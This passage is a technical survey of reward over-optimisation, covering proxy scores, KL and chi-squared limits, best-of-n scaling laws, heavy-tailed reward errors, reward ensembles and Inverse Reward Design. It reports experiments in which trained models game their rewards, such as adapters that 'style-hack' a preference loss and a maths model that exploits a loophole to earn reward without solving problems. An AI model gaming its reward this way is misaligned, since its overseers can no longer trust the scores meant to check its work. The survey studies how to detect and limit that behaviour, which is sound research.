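Both projects relied on people to look at the pictures and stop training in time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, objected that this doesn't scale, and plotted held-out scores against the training reward instead. They also compared pictures from different methods at the same aesthetic score, about 7, and from the same random seed. The DDPO and AlignProp pictures had converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight. The models also followed new prompts less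 faithfully, such as a green rabbit, four wolves in a park or a dog on the moon. These are only a handful of examples, but matching the scores was a good idea, since a method can otherwise look safer just because it has optimised less.

Loss of variety can't be seen in a single output, so a developer has to measure it across many. Hwang and Sung measured the diversity of 1,125 optimised pictures. One measure was slightly lower than for ordinary samples and another was slightly higher, which suggests that their method didn't greatly reduce variety.

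### Text that falls apart

Strong activation steering often makes text repetitive or incoherent. In the simplified model of steering strength described earlier, a few words related to the target end up with nearly all the probability. A fixed steering vector applies the same push at every position, so the text keeps repeating those words.

A score for the target concept alone would rate such text highly. To prevent this, AxBench, the steering benchmark, has a language model rate each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, then takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A reply rated 2, 2 and 0 has an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0, so adding more of the concept can't make up for broken text.

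Developers can also check coherence automatically by computing the probability the base model assigns to the text. This works for gibberish but can miss loops, because language models tend to assign high probability to a phrase that has already occurred several times. Counting repeated phrases catches these loops.

Over-optimisation sometimes makes the proxy itself worse. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B with a fixed vector, the average difference in SAE features between preferred and rejected responses. They measured success by a preference loss, which is lower when the model favours the responses that people prefer. The loss fell from 6.99 without steering to 5.39 at strength 1, then rose to 6.14 at strength 2. This kind of overshoot is easy to catch, unlike the dangerous cases in which the proxy keeps improving.

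### A policy that relied on style

The main experiment by Ferrao and colleagues was one of those cases. They froze Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and trained a small adapter to decide, at every token, which SAE features to strengthen or weaken at one layer. For each pair of responses, the training loss was

loss = −log σ(β(L₊ − L₋) − γ)

where L₊ and L₋ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses, β sets the scale and γ is the margin that training aims for. This is not a linear feature reward. But the adapter could only act through labelled features, so the researchers could see which ones the pressure to satisfy human preferences brought into play.

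A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. "Style" covered punctuation, lists, code formatting, length and tone, while "alignment" covered honesty, ethics, safety and related concepts. In the 9B model, style features rose from 12% of active features to about 42%, and alignment features fell from 19% to about 9%. Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time. The loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes, but only to 2.67 without the alignment changes. Per feature, style mattered about 5.5 times as much as alignment in the 9B model and 37 times as much in the 2B model. Even with worst-case sorting errors, the ratios would be about 3 and 22.

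They call this "style-hacking", and the numbers do show heavy reliance on style. The comparison with honesty is weaker evidence than it seems, because most requests to a chatbot don't raise ethical questions, so a better answer often doesn't need alignment features. Features for relevant knowledge or sound reasoning would have been a fairer comparison, but neither group was meant to include them.

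The 9B model was clearly damaged, but only some of the tests detected the damage. The last column is for an adapter trained without access to style features.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Trained without style features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss (lower is better) | 6.09 | 2.46 | 2.62 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 61.0% | 62.1% | 62.8% |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 33.9% | 43.7% | 40.5% |
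| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 75.7% | 0.0% | 18.6% |
| AlpacaEval, win rate of written replies | 34.7% | 0.2% | 5.6% |

The trained 2B model had almost lost the ability to write a sentence. When asked for actors who began on Broadway, it produced bold headings and bullet points but ran its words together and invented names. A developer who had chosen TruthfulQA and MMLU as held-out tests would still have concluded that the model had improved, because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions without being able to write coherently. Held-out tests need to use the kind of output that people will receive.

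Removing the style features recovered about 5 of the 34 points lost on AlpacaEval, so style accounts for only part of the collapse. The training method must also have contributed, because a 9B model whose weights were fully trained on the same objective still scored 77.8% on GSM8K. (The fully trained 2B model scored only 4.4%, down from 53.5%.)

### Length, formatting and confidence

Length is the easiest of these to monitor, but it would have been a confusing signal in Ferrao and colleagues' experiment. Both models got much worse, but replies became 16% longer in the 9B model and 30% shorter in the 2B model.

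Testing the reward directly is more informative. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a toolkit that gives a reward model pairs of replies and measures whether it scores the longer, more heavily formatted or more confident one higher. Of two popular reward models, Skywork scored the confident and formatted versions lower, while ArmoRM scored them higher. Each result comes from only two pairs, so it is weak evidence about either model, but a developer could easily write a few hundred pairs.

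The test should use rewritten text, because pushing on activations can give misleading results. When Nadaf added a direction for confidence to Skywork's activations, the reward rose by about 0.77 per unit, even though the model had given confident text lower scores. Adding a direction for hedging, which is roughly the opposite of confidence, raised it by 0.71. Both directions probably contain something more general that raises the reward.

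With a linear reward, a developer can also break down the gain exactly:

change in score = w₁ × (change in average φ₁) + w₂ × (change in average φ₂) + …

With the Titanic weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for confidence, if training moves the average features from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.8, 1.5), the score rises by 1.2, all of it from confidence. A reader can see from this breakdown that something is wrong, without a held-out scorer. But the breakdown is only as good as the feature labels, and it doesn't identify what inside the model produced the change. In Nadaf's tests, the components that contributed most to the reward were generally not those whose replacement changed the reward most.

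### Checks and false alarms

A falling held-out score shows that optimisation did harm, but the reward may not be the cause, because any strong intervention can disrupt a model. Optimising equally hard for random features helps to separate the two explanations. The robot study used this control and found that reranking by random features did no better or worse than reranking by the SAE reward.

Recomputing the correlation between proxy and goal on new outputs is another useful check, but the correlation can fall just because proxy scores vary less. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 among the base model's outputs, and training shrinks the spread of proxy scores to a quarter of what it was. The correlation then drops to 0.32 even if the slope (how much the goal improves per point of proxy score) is unchanged. The slope is therefore the better number to track.

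| What is seen | Likely cause | Check | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy rises and a held-out score falls | The reward omits something that matters | Ask people to compare outputs from before and after | The held-out scorer dislikes a harmless change of style |
| Quality falls soon after steering starts | The push itself disrupts the model | Push equally hard on random features | Too few trials to tell the two apart |
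| High-scoring outputs are no better than low-scoring ones | A feature has separated from the goal | Recompute the slope and correlation on new outputs | The scores now span too narrow a range |
| Scores exceed any in the labelled data | Features may have changed their meaning | Inspect the highest-scoring outputs by hand | The outputs really are better |
| Outputs share one style or background | One look earns the highest score | Measure variety across many prompts, at equal proxy scores | The prompts all call for similar outputs |
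| Pictures ignore colours, numbers or places in the prompt | The reward never reads the prompt | Use prompts with details that are easy to verify | The base model ignored them too |
| Words repeat or run together | Steering is too strong | Count repeated phrases and compute the base model's probability | Songs, lists and code repeat legitimately |
| Replies become longer, tidier or more confident | The score rewards style | Rewrite replies in another style and score them again | The questions need longer answers |

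### When the held-out scorer has the same flaw

A held-out scorer is only useful if it makes different mistakes from the proxy. Suppose two scorers rate pictures using the features φ₁ for composition and φ₂ for glossy lighting. The proxy is φ₁ + φ₂ and the held-out scorer is φ₁ + 0.5φ₂, but people dislike too much gloss and would rate the pictures φ₁ − 0.5φ₂. If optimisation raises composition by 0.5 and gloss by 4, the proxy score rises by 4.5 and the held-out score by 2.5, while people's ratings fall by 1.5. The held-out scorer misses the problem, even though it was fitted separately and has different weights, because it also rewards gloss.

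A second scorer is a weaker check if it reads the same embedding as the first. Two pictures with identical CLIP embeddings get identical scores from any scorer that uses only the embedding, even if one shows five legs where the other shows four. Fitting a second linear layer to new ratings doesn't help, because the embedding lacks the information needed to tell the pictures apart. The same limit applies to two probes on the same activations. In the Countdown experiments, a second probe at the same token would also have had no access to the wrong equations that the model wrote afterwards.

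Image researchers may already have met this problem without being able to recognise it. When Hwang and colleagues optimised PickScore, a reward trained on people's choices between images, without a regulariser, both held-out scores still rose, ImageReward from 0.48 to 0.52 and HPSv2 from 0.275 to 0.288. PickScore might be a better reward than the aesthetic score, partly because it takes account of the prompt. But PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so they may share its mistakes. In a larger test by Hwang and Sung, with 1,000 prompts, optimising PickScore raised HPSv2 from 0.286 to 0.315 while the aesthetic score fell from 5.71 to 5.62, a drop too small to show which explanation is right.

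Using a scorer built on a different network reduces the risk. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) lists several recent scorers based on large multimodal language models, which take both text and images as input. Human judges are more independent still, but they are slow, and small samples miss early declines. If the share of acceptable outputs falls from 55% to 50%, a developer needs roughly 800 judgements before the change and another 800 after it to distinguish the fall from chance. The early fall in the verifier's score in the first Countdown run was even smaller.

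## Does keeping outputs close to the base model prevent the failure?

People are slow to notice a decline, so developers usually try to prevent one by keeping the outputs close to the base model's. They tested the reward on outputs that the base model wrote, and the score should be most reliable for similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the limit is normally the KL penalty in the usual objective:

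maximise E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ q)

where a larger β keeps the steered distribution p closer to the base distribution q. The problem has an exact solution:

p*(x) = q(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for r(x) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

Changing p has no effect on β ln Z, and the KL term is smallest when p equals p*. The ideal steered model is therefore the base distribution reweighted by exp(r/β).

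The right Titanic reply scored 2.0 and the wrong one 2.3. If the base model writes each half the time, the steered model writes the wrong one 57% of the time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 0.1. A stronger penalty makes the wrong reply less frequent, but no value of β brings it below the original 50%.

For any linear reward, the reweighting factor is exp(w·φ(x)/β), so changing β rescales the weight vector without changing its direction, which comes from the training data.

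A KL limit bounds how far the average of a quality can move if that quality has a Gaussian distribution among the base model's outputs. With a standard deviation of σ and a KL of K nats, the average can move by at most σ√(2K) in either direction. A rate, such as the share of correct answers, can move by at most √(K/2). To be sure of losing no more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, a developer would have to keep the KL within 0.02 nats, which leaves little room for improvement. The Countdown models collapsed at a KL of 0.37 to 0.54, where the bound is far too loose to rule out a collapse.

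### Measuring the distance

Best-of-n has no penalty term, but the number of samples limits how far the outputs can move. The usual formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| Samples | KL by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 4.55 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The formula is exact if no two samples ever tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that in general it is an upper bound. For example, if a model answers a question "yes" and "no" equally often, selection can shift its output distribution by at most 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 4.55 for 256 samples. For long texts, which rarely repeat exactly, the formula should be close.

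For reinforcement learning, it matters whether a reported KL is per token or per response. The KL of a whole response is the sum over its tokens, so 0.05 nats per token adds up to 15 nats over 300 tokens.

Even a correctly measured distance from the base model is little guide to safety unless the reward is also known. With Math-Shepherd as the reward, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy had fallen below its starting level at 16 samples, a KL divergence from the base model of at most 1.84 nats. Selection with the hallucination probes that Prasad and colleagues trained still worked well at 256 samples, where the divergence could be as high as 4.55 nats.

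### How quality changes with distance

The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

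The gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, these curves fitted it well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

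The best-of-n curve expands to a√KL − b·KL, which has the same shape as the bent goal in the Gaussian example. It peaks at d = a/(2b), where d = √KL, and returns to the base model's level at twice that d, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve returns to the base level at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. If these curves apply, a developer who slightly overshoots the peak therefore loses little.

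Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the base model than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. At any given distance from the base model, training with a penalty produced a higher proxy score than training without one, but the same gold score. The penalty made training settle closer to the base model, which they describe as "akin to early stopping". They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty is a convenient way to stop training early, but it produces no better outputs than stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment.

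Gao and colleagues could measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. People's ratings can also differ from what they want, and this further gap could make the real decline start earlier.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not stop the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

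### How much distance the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL limit, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

When K is small, the limit on distance from the base model restricts the gain. Once K exceeds about ln M, there isn't enough data to support any further improvement. On this account, doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra distance.

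They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of samples at which the gold score peaked. For the smallest proxy, the predicted √(ln M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for an ln M curve and 80.3% for a √M curve. The returns to more data diminish very fast, though the results for this proxy don't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. Statistical tests on the larger proxies favoured √(ln M).

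The theory is harder to apply to a linear feature reward because it treats each response's quality as independent of every other's, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. A linear reward assumes that responses with similar features have similar quality. If the goal were linear in the features, a moderate number of comparisons could determine the weights, and the ln M ceiling would disappear. The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls. Its ideal proxy is the best estimate of quality given the data, and optimising that proxy harder makes the gain level off without reversing.

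### When rare outputs have enormous scores

The most serious theoretical objection to KL limits is that they can fail when the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL from the base model as close to zero as one likes.

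A steered model can raise its average score by very occasionally writing an extremely high-scoring output. Suppose the average score is 0 and the model writes an output scoring over 1,000 once in every 100 responses. Its average score rises by at least 10. Writing an output scoring over 100,000 once in every 10,000 responses would give the same gain. The resulting KL divergence from the base model depends on how rarely the base model writes such outputs.

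| Scores among base outputs | KL cost, scores over 1,000 | KL cost, scores over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail (chance of exceeding t is 1/t³) | 0.15 nats | 0.002 nats |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | about 5,000 nats | about 500,000 nats |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the steered model can achieve the same gain in average reward with a smaller KL divergence from the base model by aiming for more extreme outputs. At least 99% of its responses are still the base model's ordinary ones. If true utility is light-tailed, its average can hardly change at such a small KL divergence, so almost all of the gain is error in the reward.

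By contrast, if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises average utility without limit, so over-optimisation would never occur.

Real rewards seem to fall between these cases. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Scores from one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly Gaussian on 16,000 texts by Llama-7B-chat. Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But Llama was so unlikely to write it that using it for 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A more thorough search might find something worse, but heavy tails don't seem to be the usual problem with today's reward models.

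If the tails are light, the optimistic theorem seems to conflict with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because outputs with large errors tend to have features that make them worse. Optimisation can fail even when errors average zero at every level of quality. If only mediocre outputs have large errors, the highest scores will mostly belong to mediocre outputs whose errors happen to be positive.

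A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case fairly easily by capping the linear reward. The aesthetic scorer already has a cap, but scores built from raw activations or SAE features may not. A feature that is nearly always zero but occasionally very large is worth checking. Capping the reward does not fix errors that depend on quality.

### Penalising rare outputs more heavily

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the steered model and its probability under the base model. An output that has become 1,000 times more likely adds only 6.9 before averaging. The chi-squared divergence, χ², uses the ratio itself, so the same output adds about 1,000.

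*Correlated Proxies* gives a theoretical reason to prefer χ². Suppose the proxy and the goal have a correlation of ρ among the base model's outputs. If we measure both gains in standard deviations, then

goal gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

The guarantee holds only close to the base model. For Gaussian features and a correlation of 0.8, raising the proxy by one standard deviation (a KL of 0.5 nats) guarantees a goal gain of 0.27, but raising it by two gives a useless lower bound of −3.0. The guarantee ends at about 0.9 nats, which is less than the formula gives for best-of-6. Many rewards keep working well beyond that distance, but the correlation alone doesn't guarantee that they will.

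The paper compared the penalties on a chatbot and in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. It also compared two ways of measuring distance. A developer can penalise unusual actions in each situation, as standard language model training does, or penalise reaching situations that the base policy rarely reaches. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two are equivalent. The results below are median true rewards for the best penalty strength, and higher is better. (The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands, and the last two rows use the better of two versions.)

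| Penalty | Chatbot | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | 16.37 | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| None | 9.16 | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² on actions | 16.94 | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| KL on situations reached | – | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 |
| χ² on situations reached | – | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 |

Training without a penalty failed badly in every setting, so staying close to the base policy clearly helped. The choice between KL and χ² mattered much less. On the chatbot, χ² beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the 0.27 by which the KL result varied between random seeds. In the pandemic simulation, KL did best. What the penalty measured made a much bigger difference for insulin, where small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. When an agent acts over many steps, each action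 can look ordinary even as the agent reaches states it has never visited.

The comparison favours all the penalties, because the researchers used the true reward to choose each one's strength. It also does not show whether unpenalised training would have done as well if stopped early enough.

### Why drawing more samples can hurt

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains how a reward that is accurate on average can fail when a developer draws many samples. The paper measures the reward's accuracy by its average squared error, ε², over the base model's outputs. This average can be small even when the errors on rare outputs are large. If all the error falls on one output in n, the error there is √n · ε. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.2 for one output in 16, 0.4 for one in 64 and 0.8 for one in 256. Drawing n samples produces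 one such output on average, and if the error gives it the highest score, best-of-n will choose it.

Their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good alternative policy has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The other grows as √n · ε, where ε is the error in the reward, because more samples are also more likely to include a badly overrated response. The best n balances the two and can differ between prompts. Finding it requires knowing ε and how often the base model writes good responses.

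Huang and colleagues propose being pessimistic about rarely sampled outputs. Their method multiplies the base probability of each output by

max(0, (r(x) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exact solution to the objective with a χ² penalty in place of KL. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, while the KL solution grows exponentially. With β = 2 and λ = −2, an output scoring 10 gets 1.7 times the multiplier of one scoring 5. Under a KL penalty with the same β, it gets 12 times the multiplier.

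The method draws n responses and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then draws new responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first it accepts. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no output can become more than about 11 times as likely as it was under the base model. A badly overrated reply that the base model writes once in 10,000 responses would then appear about once in 1,000, however many samples are drawn. If that reply had the highest score, best-of-10,000 would return it 63% of the time.

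On grade-school mathematics, accuracy with best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy with the pessimistic method levelled off. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic method's worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. The developer must still choose β, and the method doesn't correct an error shared by many common outputs, because it guards only against errors on rare ones.

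### Finding where to stop

If a developer can measure the true goal on some outputs, those measurements can show how hard to select. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each score by its percentile u among the base model's outputs, as a fraction from 0 to 1. Best-of-n then chooses percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, whatever the original scores looked like. If g(u) is the average quality at each percentile, the expected quality of the chosen output is

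∫ g(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

and the best n is where the derivative of this expression with respect to n is zero.

As an invented example, let g(u) = u − 0.5u⁵⁰ be the quality of an output whose score is at percentile u, written as a fraction. Quality rises with the score up to about the 94th percentile, then falls by almost half at the top. The expected quality of the highest-scoring of n samples is n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 50). This is 0.49 with one sample, peaks at 0.83 with 11, and drops to 0.70 with 64 and 0.58 with 256. A fault in the top few percent of scores can therefore make choosing from 64 samples worse than choosing from 11.

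Khalaf and colleagues argue that as selection gets stronger, expected quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, which makes the turning point easy to find. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, but expected quality can peak more than once if quality rises and falls several times as the score increases. A developer should therefore check a range of settings.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point for best-of-n and two variants. The first variant draws a random number of samples and keeps the best. With the right average number of samples, the KL of its output distribution is within 0.007 nats of the ideal KL-penalised solution's at the same average score. The second, soft best-of-n, draws a fixed number of samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr), where a smaller λ makes the choice less greedy.

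In one test, the researchers made the proxy agree with the true reward except in the top 5% of scores, where a higher score meant a worse response. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with a tuned λ gave around 10% more true reward than always choosing the highest-scoring response. They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. Where over-optimisation occurred, tuning λ found the peak in true reward. For proxies that always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score.

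These experiments had gold scores for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million scores. A developer relying on human judges would have to locate the peak from far fewer. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough labels, a developer could also try several values of n and keep the best. A modest set of true measurements is more useful for setting the limit than any standard KL value.

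### Limiting the direction as well

Applying the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires only the largest plausible angle between the goal's weights and the score's, with no measurements of the goal. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) reach a closely related rule from a different starting point. They train a policy for the worst goal among those with a given correlation with the proxy. In one version, the goal must be a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights.

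The simplest case shows how this works. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and ignore the method's further requirement that no weight be negative. Let steering move the average features a distance a along the score's direction w and a distance b sideways. If the correlation is ρ, the worst-case gain in the goal is

ρ·a − √(1 − ρ²)·b

With ρ = 0.8, moving 2 forwards and 1 sideways gains at least 1.0, while moving 2 forwards and 3 sideways could lose 0.2. A KL penalty increases with distance in either direction, but here only the sideways movement can cause a loss.

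If a single step of length 1 raises the score by g, its sideways part is √(1 − g²). The worst case is then 0.8g − 0.6√(1 − g²), which is positive only if g is above 0.6. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37°, and for that angle Karwowski and colleagues' rule also stops when the score rises by less than 0.6 per unit of distance. That rule gave up much of the possible gain, and a worst-case method would probably give up a similar amount.

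In traffic and pandemic simulations, Liu and colleagues' linear version had the best worst-case results when the goal depended on the features it was given. It did worse when the goal depended on other features, while a version that assumed no particular features was barely affected. This is the omitted-feature problem again, since being cautious about known features does not reveal unknown ones. Liu and colleagues did not test the linear version on a language model, because the reward in their chatbot test had only one feature.

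They also found a practical weakness in earlier work that penalised unusual situations. That work used a small network, trained alongside the policy, to estimate the policy's distance from the base policy. When the network had too little training, its estimates were not accurate enough to stop policies from reaching situations the base policy never visited. Training it for longer reduced the problem.

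In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the directions in which a model's weights can change. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its weights change. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics problems with a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving them.

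With ordinary training and a KL coefficient of 0.001, the true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. With the restriction, it was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. The KL penalty was too weak to show what a strong one could do. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have achieved nearly as much, so the main benefit of the restriction was not having to find the right moment to stop. These are preliminary results from one model and one loophole, and the method needs clean examples of the task.

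A KL limit is worth using with a linear reward, mainly because it makes features less likely to change their meaning and rare errors less likely to dominate. Developers should set the limit by checking the real quality of outputs at several distances from the base model, and should expect to set it again for a different reward or steering method. The limit can't make up for wrong weights. In the Gaussian example, the right weights would have raised the goal's gain at the best possible limit from 1.6 to 2.4.

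## Are several rewards safer than one?

Fitting several rewards separately can help find wrong weights, because a weight that changes a lot between fits is probably unreliable. Developers usually combine the scores from such a reward ensemble by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. When the rewards are linear and share the same features, much of how well these rules work can be derived with algebra, whereas large reward models require experiments.

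### What the rules do to a linear score

Suppose each of m members scores an output with its own weights, as wᵢ·φ(x). The average score is

(w₁·φ(x) + … + wₘ·φ(x))/m = w̄·φ(x)

where w̄ is the average weight vector. The average of a hundred probes is therefore just another probe. Its weights are less noisy, because random errors in the members' weights partly cancel, but it adds no caution. The score still climbs without limit in one direction.

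The lowest score is piecewise linear because it equals one member's score in each region of feature space. It is also concave, so its slope never rises as the features move along a straight line. Using the lowest score helps when one member overrates a feature and another does not. But if every member gives the feature a positive weight, the lowest score still grows without limit as the feature increases.

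A disagreement penalty gives

w̄·φ(x) − κ√(φ(x)ᵀCφ(x))

where C is the covariance matrix of the members' weights and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the standard deviation of the members' scores for that output. Pushing the features in some direction pays only if the average score rises faster than κ times this standard deviation.

As an invented example, let φ₁ be jargon and φ₂ a confident tone, and give three members the weights (1.5, 1), (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 1). Readers mildly dislike both features, so the true weights are (−0.5, −0.5). The members disagree about jargon and all make the same mistake about confidence. With κ = 1, the scores are:

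| Reply | Members' scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty | Readers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full of jargon (4, 0) | 6, 2, −2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Overconfident (0, 4) | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 |

Averaging the members' scores ranks the jargon-filled reply above the plain one, but both cautious rules correctly reject it. None of the three rules guards against the overconfident reply, because the members all give it the same score. Caution also has a drawback, since the same rules would have rejected the jargon even if readers had liked it.

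Developers of large reward models often create different ensemble members by changing only the random seed. This doesn't work for a logistic probe with standard L2 regularisation, because the probe has a single best set of weights for a given dataset and every seed produces the same probe. The probes in an ensemble have to differ in their training data or their features.

### Errors that every member shares

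The differences between m weight vectors span at most m − 1 dimensions. Five probes on Gemma-3-12B's 3,840-dimensional activation vectors therefore leave at least 3,836 independent directions in which the disagreement penalty is zero. Many of those directions may be harmless, but a model in training can move along any that raise the score.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a developer cannot find the shared errors from the members' scores without outside information or further assumptions. If we add any quantity to the true quality of each output and subtract it from every member's error, all the scores stay the same. In the example, the scores would still be 4, 4 and 4 if readers loved confidence.

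They also calculate how much averaging helps. If each member's error has variance σ² and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

v = σ²(1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m)

With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 60% of a single member's, and no number of members can bring it below 50%. If large errors are about as rare as in a Gaussian distribution, then when a developer keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, that output's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, apart from any constant error for that prompt. By this measure, using five members with 1,024 outputs is as safe as using one member with 64, which is a useful gain, though drawing more samples can cancel it.

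Estimating ρ requires a separate measure of quality, and random noise in that measure looks exactly like an error that all the members share. To cancel this noise, Afrin and Shihab propose using two quality measures whose errors are unrelated, such as a verifier and a judge from a different model family, and computing the covariance between the members' errors found with one and those found with the other.

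*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. As an ensemble grows, the model trained on its average reward approaches the best model for the members' long-run average reward. This is also the best model for the true reward if the members are unbiased, but if they share a bias, training converges on the best model for the biased reward.

### Treating the stated weights as evidence

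The argument for caution about linear rewards is older than these language-model ensembles. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that designers choose weights with particular situations in mind. A robot should therefore treat the stated weights as evidence about what the designer wants, and remember where that evidence came from. Their model of the designer is

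P(w̃ given w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

where w̃ is the stated weight vector, w* is the true one, and φ̃ is the average feature vector of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. A larger β means a more skilful designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability distribution over the true weights.

Suppose a designer trains a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the designer's weight of zero is no evidence that lava is harmless. The robot samples plausible weight vectors, some of which penalise lava heavily. It treats them as an ensemble, scoring each route by its lowest reward under any of the vectors, and picks the route with the highest score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the expected reward would make no use of the uncertainty, because it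 is the same as planning with the average weights.

If a feature never varies in the training data, refitted L2-regularised probes all give it a weight of zero, which treats it as harmless. The Bayesian robot's sample instead contains a wide range of weights for that feature, so the disagreement appears where evidence is missing.

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where the robot had to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They counted how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the task:

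- The robot had a feature for lava, but the designer had never needed to set its weight.
- Two sensors gave the same readings in training, but in the test one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass.
- The robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square, and the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target.
- The designer trained a classifier for the three known terrains and put the reward on its outputs.

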